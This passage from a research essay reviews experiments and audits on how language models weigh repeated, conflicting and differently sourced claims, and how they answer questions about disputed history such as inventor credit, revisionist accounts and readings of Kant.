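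Pizzochero and Dellaferrera suggest that a judge probably couldn't tell the two populations apart, because their error bars overlap. That seems wrong, since wide error bars overlap easily and a judge who saw charts of the individual ratings could pick out the bell shapes at once.

The model was also less realist than the people it imitated, by 7.7 points for physicists and 5.6 for philosophers. It correctly made physicists more realist than philosophers, but the gap was about half as large as among the humans. It scored higher than the humans on coherence, and Pizzochero and Dellaferrera remark that one might "provocatively suggest that machines are better philosophers". Their measure reverses the ratings for anti-realist statements, then gives a high score to anyone whose ratings are close together. A respondent who answered 50 to everything would score as perfectly coherent, so some of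 the model's advantage may come from the same narrowness.

The average gap for physicists barely changed with newer models, from 8.6 points with GPT-4 to 8.5 with GPT-5-nano. Both models are well behind today's leading ones, so the exact numbers may be out of date. The survey statements were also about people's views of physics, and none concerned what a past thinker meant. If the same narrowing occurred with Kant, most simulated specialists would mildly favor the one-world reading, while real specialists are split into two camps.

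Researchers have begun to give models the PhilPapers questions. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views Do AIs Take* describes how David Freeborn, a professor at its London campus, gave the 2020 survey to a variety of models. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, an informal test of five older models on the survey's core questions, asked each one how it would answer "if you had opinions on them". One reply chose the correspondence theory of truth and said it would switch the trolley. This is a reasonable way to find out which views a model favours, but picking "one world" for Kant does not show whether a model knows that many philosophers would pick the other answer. Testing that would require asking the model how specialists divide and comparing its estimate with a count of the relevant specialists.

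## Experiments on repetition, source and coherence

When a model picks the one-world reading of Kant, its answer does not show why. Its training data may contain more pages that favour that reading, those pages may come from sources the model gives more weight, or the reading may be easier to learn. To separate these causes, researchers write the conflicting texts themselves and change one feature at a time. They usually invent the people and facts so that the model cannot already know the answer.

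A claim can appear in a model's training data, where it changes the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it answers), or in the prompt alongside the question, which leaves the parameters unchanged. When a student asks a chatbot with a search tool about Kant, the answer depends on both, but researchers can learn little about one from an experiment on the other.

### Sources in the prompt

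Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. They took tables describing 373 fictional entities, such as people, buildings and organisations, and changed one entry at a time, for example a date of birth. This produced 7,440 pairs of equally plausible tables that conflict on a single point. The model read both tables and chose between two answers, A and B.

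The researchers then attributed each table to an invented source: a government agency, a newspaper, a private person, or a social media user with a name like @GrantedMortal7505. They measured how much the labels changed the answer:

source preference = P(A when the sources are named) − P(A when they are not)

Here P(A) is the probability that the model gives to answer A. Suppose this is 55 per cent without labels, and 70 per cent when A is attributed to an agency and B to a social media user. The model's preference for the agency is then 15 points. Subtracting the unlabelled probability removes any preference the model already had for a particular date or profession. Schuster and colleagues also showed every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour whichever answer is in a certain position, and averaged the result over all the pairs.

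Every model preferred a table with a source to one without. Eleven of the 13 preferred governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and the combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. All 13 also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. Academic titles had only a weak effect. If the preference for popularity extends to books, which the experiment did not test, a best-selling history of philosophy would have an advantage over a monograph on Kant's concept of appearances.

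Nothing in the prompt showed which table was right, so the best answer was that the question could not be settled. Most models seldom chose that answer when the researchers offered it as an option. The largest Olmo model gave it a probability of 0.2 per cent, while one Qwen model gave it 59.4 per cent before any source labels appeared and 45.8 per cent afterwards.

### A majority or a repeat

Schuster and colleagues then tested a government agency against social media users, varying both the number of users and the number of times their table appeared. The shifts below are changes in the average source preference, measured relative to the case of one user against one agency.

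| Support for the social media claim | Copies of the table | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, with a table each | 2 | 33.9 points |
| Two users, named together on one table | 1 | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same table twice | 2 | 30.0 points |

When the table appeared twice, all 13 models came to favour the social media claim, even if both copies came from the same user. When a single table came from two users, they still favoured the agency's claim. Their apparent preference for majority views was therefore mostly repetition bias, a tendency to favour a claim because it appears more often, regardless of who makes it.

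A historian would do almost the reverse, and might count a second user as a second witness if she found the information herself, but would never count a second copy of the first user's table as one. People make the same mistake, though. Psychologists have found that people rate a statement as more accurate when they hear it again, sometimes even when they have reason to distrust the source.

The researchers also told the models to assess the sources behind each answer, and that simple repetition "should not influence your choice". This instruction helped more against a repeated table than against a real majority, as it should. But in most cases it did not restore the original ranking of sources. The models had to answer with a single letter and could not reason first, so the experiment may underestimate how much an instruction can help a model that works through the sources before it answers.

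### Counting copies as witnesses

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested the historian's question more directly. They gave four models 80 lies about invented people, written as news reports, and asked whether each claim was true. With one report, Llama 3.2 accepted 6 per cent of the lies and phi4 accepted 21 per cent. With three identical reports from different outlets, the figures rose to 71 and 90 per cent. Both models treated copies as strong extra evidence, although in the earlier calculation about five witnesses, the four who copied the first added nothing.

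Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93 per cent of the lies after a single report, so copies of the report could raise that rate only slightly. With copies, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 64 to 76 per cent, which could be chance, but it accepted every lie when the three reports used different wording. That would be sensible if different wording meant separate reporting, but the experimenters had written all three reports.

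The outlets' names mattered too. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the lies. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition by a single user did sway a version of the same model. The difference may be due to the task, since their prompts contained a rival claim and these did not. A model's repetition bias evidently varies between tasks.

Metales and colleagues also added a note to the prompt saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. The note had no clear effect on Llama 3.2 or phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from accepting 76 per cent of the lies to accepting none, and also stopped accepting true claims about invented people. A source critic would have treated the reprints as a single report, for which the acceptance rate was 64 per cent. Gemini treated the note as a warning against the story, although the note only identified the reports as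 having one source.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, reports that most models discount exact repetitions much more strongly than their response to a single message would predict. Prior knowledge also limits the effect of repetition. When the lies contradicted facts that phi4 and the two Gemini models had already learned, three copies raised acceptance from 6 or 7 per cent to between 16 and 31 per cent. Models are trained on a great deal of text about Kant, so a few copied web pages would probably change their answers about him less than their answers about an invented person.

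### When a second report is worth something

Most secondary accounts are neither pure copies nor fully independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for such cases, which holds when the sources' errors follow a bell curve with the same spread:

number of independent sources = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of sources and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Five sources count as five if ρ is 0, about 1.7 if it is 0.5, and one if it is 1. Nobody can measure ρ for five commentators on Kant, but it is unlikely to be exactly 0 or 1.

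Shao and colleagues tested four models from late 2026 on puzzles where the right answer is a probability that can be calculated. Two sources each made three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report had a 65 per cent chance of being correct. The prompt stated how closely reports from the same source depended on each other. The researchers then told the models to count each source only once.

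Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this rule almost perfectly, which made their answers less accurate when reports from the same source erred independently. Their answers had been very close to the exact probability without the rule, but with it their root-mean-square error was about 21 percentage points, because the rule discarded two of every three useful reports. The rule made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were pure copies.

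These two leading models can therefore weigh dependent reports well when someone tells them how dependent the reports are. A web page about Kant doesn't come with that information, so the model would have to work out, for example, that a study guide paraphrases an encyclopedia entry. Tracing such dependence is the part of source criticism that takes historians the most labour.

This is hard for software too. In Metales and colleagues' simulation, showing a model only one report from each detected group of copies cut the share of copied lies it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points. But the detector compared wording, and it missed all 600 articles that the researchers had asked models to reword. A second method flagged reports that added few new names, numbers or quotations to an earlier one. It caught between 81 and 91 per cent of the reworded articles, but only 17 per cent of real articles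 that shared a source with another, because journalists usually add details.

The second test would probably also make the opposite error on philosophy. Two scholars who have each studied the *Critique* for years will both mention Jacobi, Berkeley and the 1787 preface, and the test might classify one scholar's account as a copy of the other's.

### Training a model to ignore repeats

Since instructions helped only partly, Schuster and colleagues tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a narrow task. They used Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest of the 13 models. The teacher was an unchanged copy of the model, and the student was a copy with a small set of adjustable parameters added.

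The teacher answered prompts in which each table appeared once. The student answered the same prompts with one table repeated, and training penalised it for departing from the teacher's probabilities. A second penalty, with a quarter of the weight, applied to departures on prompts without repetition, which kept the student from losing its preferences among sources altogether. The training examples came from 12 fictional entities and used only newspapers and private people as sources, so that the researchers could test the student on other entities, with agencies and social media users as sources.

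They combined this training with a prompt that asked the model to consider the sources. In comparisons between an agency and a table with no source, the effect of repetition on the model's preference fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, a reduction of 79.2 per cent. The ordinary preference for the agency also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5. In comparisons between an agency and a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

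This is a large improvement, but it comes from one small model and short tables. The method also takes the teacher's ranking of sources as given. If a model favours institutions over individuals, it would presumably favour a bishop such as Irenaeus over the Gnostics he attacked, and the training would make it do so more reliably. Schuster and colleagues note that individual marginalised voices can be more credible than an institution, and that no ranking of sources is right in every context.

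### Knowing that a source is bad

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) measures whether models act on what they can tell about a source's quality. Ahdritz and Kleiman generated documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, fan fiction and unattributed conspiracy writing. They warned the models in every task to ignore untrustworthy documents.

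The better models usually answered correctly when a trustworthy document contradicted an untrustworthy one. When *Britannica* contradicted fan fiction, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a wrong answer or none 24.3 per cent of the time, and o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, did so 2.3 per cent of the time. When the fan fiction was the only document with an answer, the models should have declined to answer, but o4-mini repeated the story's figure 96.7 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this least often, at 71.3 per cent.

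So a bad source did the most damage when no other source contradicted it. Many sources discuss Kant, so a model is likely to have others that contradict a bad one. A minor thinker may have only one or two accounts online, leaving the model with no conflicting account to compare against.

Models also include information from bad sources in their summaries. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about a fictional agency, its reasoning identified fan fiction as creative writing to be treated with caution, but it still named a grant programme that existed only in the story. When asked directly, the models could identify the better sources. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) uses a related design that varies whether two messages come from the same record or from two different ones. Shao and colleagues cite it as showing that a model can recognise such a cue without using it.

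All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A historian would also find the standard of success odd, because Ahdritz and Kleiman sort sources into classes and count any use of the worst class as an error. Langlois and Seignobos warned against sorting authors this way. A filter for hostile sources would have removed Irenaeus, who turned out to have summarised much of the Gnostic myth accurately.

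### Frequency in training

There is less evidence about training, partly because experiments on it cost more. He, He and colleagues (2025) used Olmo models in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* because anyone can search their training data. They counted how often millions of names occur in that data, then asked the models about facts that can be stated in either direction. One model accepted that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego.

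This pattern was general. For marriages between a very common name and a rare one, the largest model recognised 70.9 per cent when the question started with the common name and 45.0 per cent when it started with the rare one. When both names were common, the order made no real difference. He and colleagues suspect that famous people appear more often as the subject of a sentence, so the model trains on more text that continues from their names.

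This experiment suggests that a question about Christian Garve may get a poorer answer than a question about Kant that covers the same facts. A researcher who tests models on intellectual history should therefore ask about the same facts starting from each thinker. The experiment does not show that models favor the more frequent of two readings, because it includes no rival claims.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) comes closer to testing rival claims. Its experiments continued the training of existing models on 40 sentences about each of a set of people, and varied only how the sentences were divided between competing associations. In all nine combinations of model and random seed, the model leaned towards the association that appeared more often. The effect was about ten times as strong in Ministral as in Llama. Frequency in training can therefore cause a preference, but these results give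 no basis for predicting its size in another model.

Repetition may also matter less after the model has learned a claim. Metales and colleagues trained a small model on a stream of news. It absorbed 86 per cent of the lies about invented people when it learned from every copy, and 83 per cent when it learned from only the first report. However, their procedure kept replaying old claims, so the model saw even a lie that arrived once more than one time.

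### Coherent errors

Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, found that frequency in the training data does not always determine which answer a model favors. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on worked mathematics problems, half with correct solutions and half with wrong ones. Each model was then given a new problem with a correct and an incorrect solution, and Krestnikov recorded which solution the model assigned a higher probability.

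When each wrong solution contained a different random error, the smallest model favoured the correct solution in 83.1 per cent of pairs and the largest in 89.1 per cent. When all the wrong solutions of one type followed a single false rule, such as a × b = a × (b − 1), the preference disappeared, and models of every size favoured the correct solution in between 47 and 53 per cent of pairs.

Krestnikov's explanation is compression. A model that predicts text well has in effect found a short description of it. One correct rule covers thousands of solutions, but the model must memorise each random error separately. A single false rule is as short as the true one, so training favours neither.

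Models then favour whichever of two equally short rules appears more often. When 80 per cent of the solutions were wrong, the smallest model still favoured the correct solution in 69 per cent of pairs if the errors were random, but in only 9.6 per cent if they all followed one rule.

In another condition, addition and subtraction each followed a simple false rule, but the two rules were inconsistent with each other, so subtracting a number no longer undid adding it. The models still had no preference for correct solutions (49 per cent). It seems to be enough that each error is regular, so "consistency" may be the wrong word for what the false rules have in common.

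Mixing false rules had a large effect. When the wrong solutions to each type of problem followed one of two false rules at random, the smallest model favoured the correct solution in 77.6 per cent of pairs. With ten rules, the figure rose to 88.3 per cent. Ending each solution with a check of its result, such as substituting the answer back into the equation, also helped. The smallest model then favoured the correct solution in 70.9 per cent of pairs, even when the wrong solutions followed a single false rule. The largest model did so in only 60.6 per cent, though that figure comes from just two training runs.

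Krestnikov trained models of every size for 5,000 steps and warns that the larger ones may be undertrained, which makes the differences between sizes less certain. The contrast between random errors and a single false rule is more certain because it appeared at every size.

### Whether a mistaken history is like a false rule

A dominant historical account can closely resemble one of these false rules. A writer can apply "Defenders of free markets got their ideas from Darwin" to Spencer, Sumner or almost any other figure of the period. The corrections are separate facts about each man, such as how rarely Sumner mentioned Darwin. The true rule in the mathematics experiment was as short as the false one, but here the truth takes longer to describe, so a model that favoured short descriptions might favour the mistake.

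By the same reasoning, critics of an account are at a disadvantage when they disagree with each other. Many specialists reject the old category of Gnosticism but propose different replacements. Even if these critics outnumbered the category's defenders, each alternative might appear too rarely or too irregularly for a model to prefer it. A reading that presents Hume's essays as a system would also be easier to learn than one that leaves them unsystematic, so a model could develop what Skinner called the mythology of coherence without copying it from any historian.

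There are several reasons to doubt that the findings from mathematics carry over to ordinary prose. Krestnikov repeated the experiment with plain-English text about an invented world that followed 15 rules, and the models preferred the correct version over random errors only 57.7 per cent of the time. A vague sentence can appear beside its opposite without an obvious contradiction, which is seldom true of an equation.

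Historical writing also names its sources. A model that reads "Hofstadter argued" and "Bannister replied" can learn both accounts and when to expect each, whereas the training solutions had no label showing which rule would follow. Historical claims can also be checked against evidence. For example, the claim that Spencer favoured colonialism has to be reconciled with what he published against it in 1851. But such checks are far less regular than substituting a number into an equation, and many popular accounts never make them.

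The models were also small, with at most 86 million parameters, while the smallest model that Schuster and colleagues tested has 3 billion. To test whether a mistaken history behaves like a false rule, researchers would have to train larger models on invented histories in which the simple account is wrong and the details are right.

### Conflicts over facts and conflicts over meaning

None of these experiments concerns what a text means. A person has only one date of birth, so at most one of two conflicting tables is correct, and a model that chooses one may be right. But a model that chooses between the one-world and two-world readings of Kant should also mention that specialists disagree. Ahdritz and Kleiman marked a model wrong when it gave both contradictory figures. That rule makes sense for an agency's budget, but it would penalise the best short answer about Kant, which gives both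 readings.

The number of people who support a claim also matters differently in interpretive disputes than in factual ones. A date of birth is no more likely to be right because many people repeat it, unless they checked it. A reading of Kant isn't correct just because many specialists hold it either, but a student learning about the debate needs to know how many do. A model trained to ignore repetition entirely might lose track of which readings have wide support and which have a single defender.

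The rankings of sources don't help either, because the rival readers of Kant are mostly professors with similar credentials. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) is more relevant. It describes a test in which fictional informants with known records of accuracy offer natural or spiritual explanations of the same event. The task doesn't make either explanation correct, so the researchers can measure only how much an informant's record affects the model's trust. But explaining an event is different from interpreting a text, and there is no agreed record of how often Kant scholars have been right about him.

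A closer experiment would use an invented philosopher. Researchers could write a short treatise with passages that support two readings, then add commentaries by scholars who had studied it and paraphrases by people who had read only one commentary. They could vary the number of paraphrases while keeping the treatise and commentaries the same. If the model's description of the scholarly debate changed with the number of paraphrases, that would show that repetition bias affects how the model represents interpretations.

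## Audits of models on disputed history

An audit asks existing models the kinds of questions people ask chatbots about real thinkers and events, and records the answers. It shows auditors what a user would read, but usually not what a model learned or why it gave a particular answer. The available audits of disputed history mostly concern inventions, wars and rulers. They test whom a model credits or blames, so they are only a partial guide to how it would describe a dispute over what Kant meant.

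### Who invented the radio?

In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited how models assign credit for 21 inventions and discoveries, each with documented claimants from at least two nations. In June 2026 they asked 11 models 1,380 questions in 12 languages, repeating each question five times, and got 75,896 usable answers. Some questions were open ("Who invented the radio?"), while others named two claimants and asked which of them it was.

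The answers presented the credit as contested in 60.5 per cent of cases, gave a main claimant but mentioned a rival or a dispute in 34.9 per cent, and gave one name as settled fact in 4.6 per cent. Guey and colleagues call this last kind of answer "erasure". Language models sorted the answers. Where two of them sorted the same answers, they agreed 97.0 per cent of the time on whether an answer was an erasure, but only 79.1 per cent of the time on which of the three categories it belonged to. The split between the two larger groups is therefore much less certain than the share of erasures.

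The language of the question changed which names appeared. In this table, a claimant's language is the main language of the nation making the claim.

| Claimant | Invention | Named when asked in the claimant's language | Named when asked in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popov | Radio | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | Movable type | 98% | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont | Airplane | 81% | 66% |
| Reis | Telephone | 65% | 51% |
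| Choe Yun-ui | Movable type | 71% | 59% |
| Wright brothers | Airplane | 99% | 98% |
| Newton | Calculus | 100% | 100% |

Alexander Popov, whom Russia honours every year on Radio Day, gained the most mentions when models answered in the claimant's own language. The same model named him far more often in Russian than in English or Hindi. Answers in a claimant's own language were slightly shorter on average, so the extra mentions did not come from longer answers.

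Guey and colleagues also estimated that, across all the claimants, asking in the claimant's language multiplied the odds of a mention by 1.80 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.33 to 2.43). The estimate adjusts for the length of the answer, the form of the question, and how prominent and how officially celebrated each claimant is. An increase of this size would raise a 50 per cent chance of a mention to 64 per cent, but a 98 per cent chance only to 98.9 per cent.

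This arithmetic explains why language hardly affected the results for Newton or the Wright brothers, but not why models name them so reliably. One likely reason is that writers who argue for the less famous claimant have to mention the more famous one. A Russian article arguing for Popov can hardly avoid Guglielmo Marconi, the Italian whom most of the world credits with radio, but an English article about Marconi can easily leave out Popov. Commentary on philosophers probably has the same asymmetry, since a scholar who defends an unusual reading of Kant has to describe the usual one first.

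An answer can also acknowledge a dispute but leave out one of the parties. Only 0.8 per cent of the answers about radio were erasures, but about half of those in languages other than Russian did not mention Popov. Most of the radio questions named two claimants, and Popov was not always one of them, so models often discussed only the two who were named. An auditor who checked only whether an answer about Kant mentioned disagreement would miss the same kind of omission.

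### How the wording changes the answer

The overall erasure rate of 4.6 per cent understates what a beginner would see. Someone who has never heard of Popov will ask the open question, and 11.2 per cent of answers to open questions were erasures, compared with 3.1 per cent when the question named two claimants. The overall rate is closer to the lower figure because only 21 of the 115 questions (18 per cent) were open, one per dispute in each language.

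The mix of questions also affects comparisons between disputes. Models gave a single name in 23.6 per cent of answers about insulin, usually Frederick Banting rather than the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu. A third of the insulin questions were open, against one in fifteen of the radio questions, which probably explains part of the difference between the two. It can't explain all of the variation, because calculus had the same mix of questions as insulin and 99 per cent of the answers presented the credit as contested. The quarrel between Newton and Leibniz is famous, and models learn that there was a dispute from accounts of calculus that repeat it. That is mildly encouraging for Kant, because encyclopedias usually present the one-world and two-world readings as a debate.

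The kind of text a user asks for also matters. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) built HistoricalMisinfo, a dataset of 500 events from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries in 45 countries and regions. For each event, they wrote a factual account based on mainstream scholarship and a "revisionist" one promoted by a government or political movement. They asked five models about every event in 11 formats, including a plain question, a textbook passage, a museum label and a social media post. Three other models judged whether each answer was closer to the factual account.

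By majority vote, the share of answers that were no closer to the factual account than to the revisionist one ranged from 10.6 per cent for Grok-3-mini to 31.6 per cent for Mistral-7B. Posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches did worst, while fact checks and textbook passages were among the best. Few of the bad answers endorsed the revisionist account outright. The most common fault was leaving out or softening the worst facts, for instance by describing a state-organised famine as "agricultural difficulties".

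When Ortu and colleagues explicitly asked models for the revisionist version, between 80.7 and 96.9 per cent of answers failed the test, which they call a systemic failure. The result shows that these models will write propaganda on request, but it is poor evidence of how they would answer someone who wanted to know what happened. Such requests can also be legitimate, since a history teacher might ask for a Soviet press release as a classroom exercise.

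Even the ordinary failures are hard to interpret. One prompt was a request for a museum label about "a significant industrial accident" in the Soviet Union in 1957. The intended accident was the explosion of a nuclear waste tank at Kyshtym, which Soviet officials concealed, but the prompt did not name it. The model described a burst dam that swept away villages. That is a bad answer, but the vague prompt made a guess more likely, and nothing in the answer promotes the Soviet version.

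No professional historians helped to write the accounts or judge the answers. The results also depended heavily on which model did the judging. For the same set of GPT-4.1-mini answers, the failure rate was 8.3 per cent according to one judging model and 28.2 per cent according to another. Five people also rated 30 of the answers, and the judging models' majority verdict matched theirs 86.2 per cent of the time, which is reasonable agreement but on a very small sample.

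HistoricalMisinfo also has a limitation that a better judge could not fix. It treats the mainstream account as correct, so a model that repeated a mistaken mainstream account would get full marks. It also faults answers that give both versions equal standing. This is right when one version is a state's denial of an atrocity, but it would be wrong for the two main readings of Kant.

In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) gave 13 models 14 statements about Romanian history in Romanian, English, Hungarian and Russian, after consulting a professional medievalist about the wording. For each statement, the models had to answer yes or no, rate their agreement from 1 to 10, and write an essay. The models often contradicted themselves, for example by answering yes and then giving a low rating.

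Models sometimes changed their yes-or-no answers when asked the same question again. Across four identical runs, they gave the same answer every time in 75 per cent of cases in English and Hungarian, 78 per cent in Romanian and 81 per cent in Russian. An auditor who asked each question only once in each language would therefore find many differences between languages that were due only to chance.

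Some differences look too large for that. The models nearly always agreed, in all four languages, that the wartime Antonescu regime was responsible for the crimes of the Holocaust in Romania. But answers in Russian matched the overall consensus only 15 per cent of the time on whether the communist ruler Nicolae Ceaușescu's early contributions to people's welfare were "irrefutable". Cocu and colleagues attribute such gaps to national narratives in the training data. Translation may also have contributed, since a word like "irrefutable" can easily become stronger or weaker in another language.

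One of the Romanian statements is that Michael the Brave, who briefly ruled Wallachia, Transylvania and Moldavia in 1600, was pursuing a national goal of uniting all Romanians. This is close to the disputes of intellectual historians. Skinner would ask whether anyone in 1600 could have had such a goal, and might well call the claim prolepsis. The statement produced some of the largest gaps between Romanian and Hungarian answers. But the prompt required a one-word answer and forbade "It depends", so even a model that could have described the historians' debate well had no way to do so.

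A user can also ask for a particular point of view. Lamia, Hossain and Khan (2025), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, had GPT-4o describe each of 197 events from 2000 to 2025 twice, once as someone directly affected and once as someone further away. The directly affected speakers used more language typical of their assigned role, averaging 0.458 on a measure of exaggeration, compared with 0.384 for the more distant speakers.

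A separate program estimated the probability that the two descriptions of an event contradicted each other. The average was 0.07, though a few pairs scored above 0.8. Lamia and colleagues report that the average is significantly above zero, but a probability can't fall below zero, so almost any set of texts would pass that test. The choice of roles also built in some of the conflict. For example, the roles for the Illinois governor's 2003 decision to commute 167 death sentences were a murder victim's relative and a campaigner for criminal justice reform. The result is still a useful warning for anyone who asks a model to explain Kant "as a Kantian would", because the answer may reflect the assigned role at the expense of Kant's own views.

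### When models agree with each other

Models could agree because the evidence is clear or because they learned from similar text. *Cultural Biases of Large Language Models and Humans in Historical Interpretation* (Celli and Spathoulas, 2025) compared agreement among three models with agreement among three students with no training in history. Both groups read short descriptions of 106 decades, from early Rome to modern China, and assigned each decade to a phase in a cycle of growth and decline.

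Celli and Spathoulas measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. With five phases to choose from, the models scored 0.330 and the students 0.091. With three phases, the students scored slightly higher, at 0.253 to the models' 0.228. When Celli and Spathoulas suggested a standard sequence of phases to start from, the two groups scored almost the same on the five-phase task, 0.274 and 0.258. The claim that models agree more than people therefore rests mostly on one version of one task, and on a comparison with beginners. In earlier research, three people reached 0.455 on a similar task after a training session.

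Celli and Spathoulas also tested for cultural bias with a single decade, China in the 1960s. The theory behind the five phases classifies the decade as "growth", on the grounds that the Cultural Revolution created a new and cohesive culture. All the students and one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, classified it as a crisis, which Celli and Spathoulas count as Eurocentric bias. But the description given to the students and models mentions chaos, economic decline and millions of people purged or persecuted, which a reader from anywhere could call a crisis. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose "growth", but the experiment doesn't show whether they understood the Chinese case better or simply followed the theory in the prompt.

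Tucker's condition is that the people who agree should be a heterogeneous group. Three models trained on much the same web pages hardly meet it, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

### Makers, languages and training

If models only passed on their training text, two models trained on similar text should describe the same person similarly in the same language. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models about 3,991 politically relevant people, using whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. The first prompt was open-ended, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, the same model then rated how favourable the description was on a five-point scale.

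Both the prompt's language and the maker's region affected which people the models favoured. American models answering in English were notably more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed when answering in the same language. In English, Google's Gemini favoured people associated with progressive causes more than xAI's Grok did.

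An advantage of the design is that people really do ask such questions. Its main weakness is that each model rated its own descriptions, so a low rating could reflect either an unfavourable description or strict rating. The 3,991 people include some philosophers and historians, but tone is little guide to interpretation, since a model could write warmly about a philosopher and misstate the argument of every book. The models are also two years old, and Buyl and colleagues did not investigate why they differed, because most developers publish too little about how they build their models.

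Two later papers propose different causes. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, argue from six studies that governments already influence models through the training data. Models are more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom, and commercial models give more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and the other studies are meant to strengthen the causal claim. Bladon and a co-author (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, instead trace geopolitical bias to post-training, amplified by the language of the prompt.

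Both explanations could be right about different models or different questions. Waight and colleagues' explanation fits the differences between languages well, and the post-training explanation fits those between Gemini and Grok. But developers also choose their own training text, so the differences between Gemini and Grok might start in pretraining. The most direct check is to ask a model the same questions before and after post-training.

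Celli and Samal's *Monitoring Historical Cultural Hacking in Large Language Models* includes something close to that comparison, though this was not its purpose. Three American and three Chinese models filled in a table about five countries from 1600 to 2000, giving each country's population, territory, social structure and main source of elite power. The Chinese models tended to attribute elite power to force, and the American ones to wealth and the management of opinion. But one of the models counted as American, Perplexity's R1 1776, is a version of the Chinese DeepSeek R1 that Perplexity modified to remove Chinese censorship.

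On elite power, the answers of R1 1776 and the original DeepSeek model correlated at only 0.34, compared with 0.82 between DeepSeek and another Chinese model, Qwen. Later training may have changed how the model interprets history, but simple error explains the study's low correlations at least as well as training or culture does. The two related models correlated even less (0.27) on the size of each country's territory, which removing censorship is unlikely to affect. Celli and Samal also ran each model only once, and they coded the sources of power as numbers, from 0.0 for infrastructure to 0.3 for wealth, although the sources have no natural order.

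Guey and colleagues tested one version of the inheritance explanation, that models name Popov more often in Russian because Russian text about him is plentiful. If so, the size of a claimant's Wikipedia article in a language should account for much of the effect. Adding article size to a version of their analysis lowered the odds ratio for language only slightly, from 1.59 to 1.50, and article size had no clear effect of its own. Choe Yun-ui, the Korean claimant to movable type, gained 11 points in Korean, although the researchers found no official commemoration of him.

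This is modest evidence against the simplest version of inheritance, in which the longest article determines the answer. Wikipedia is a tiny part of a model's training data, and a long article in one language is often a translation from another. News, school materials and forums may differ much more between countries. The pattern could also come from how models write rather than what they learned. The models nearly always answered in the language of the question, and a Russian name may be more likely to appear in a Russian sentence. Guey and colleagues propose asking in one language and requiring the answer in another, which would separate the effects of writing and learning.

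### Which scholars models cite

Reading lists give more direct evidence about secondary sources than lists of inventors do. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audits the references that ten models produced in four academic fields. Among the references confirmed to exist, the median citation count ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to 1,132 for GPT-5-nano, compared with medians of 50 to 100 for the fields themselves. Between 77 and 92 per cent of the confirmed references were open access, a much higher share than in the literature as a whole.

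The two GPT-5 models showed the strongest preference for famous works. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the weakest preference and also invented references most often. Repetition would explain this pattern, because a title that appears in thousands of bibliographies is easier to reproduce correctly than one that appears in ten. A model may therefore make few mistakes because it keeps to the titles that appeared most often in its training data.

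However, the median paper in a field is a demanding comparison, because few people would recommend it. A good teacher's reading list also favours well-known works. A fairer audit would compare models with the reading lists and review articles that specialists write for the same audience. Academic search tools also steer human readers towards famous work. *Biases in Scholarly Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that most of these tools already use citation counts to order their results. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) calls the outcome by its usual name, the "Matthew effect", in which much-cited work attracts still more citations.

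When an interpretation has been revised, the age of a recommended work matters more than its fame, but findings conflict on whether language models favour older or newer work. *The Unique Taste of LLMs for Papers* (2024) describes a 2023 study in which Eduard Petiska asked ChatGPT for literature reviews in ten branches of environmental science. The chatbot favoured older, highly cited papers from well-known journals. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reports that later experiments by Algaba and colleagues also found a preference for highly cited papers, but for more recent ones. Differences in the models, fields or standard of comparison could explain the conflict.

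A model that favours fame and age would recommend Hofstadter's book to a student of social Darwinism, since it has had 35 more years than Bannister's to collect citations, while a model that favours recent work might skip both. Recommending an old book isn't necessarily a mistake. *The leading AI models are now good historians* says that ChatGPT used to invent sources or suggest the History Channel's website, and praises newer models for suggestions such as Peter Burke's 1969 book on the Renaissance sense of the past.

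A citation does not show where an answer came from. Unless a model has searched for the work, it produces the reference the same way it produces the rest of its text. It could describe Kant in the words of a study guide and then cite Henry Allison's book. An audit of inherited framing therefore has to examine an answer's claims as well as its citations.

### A test of inherited readings

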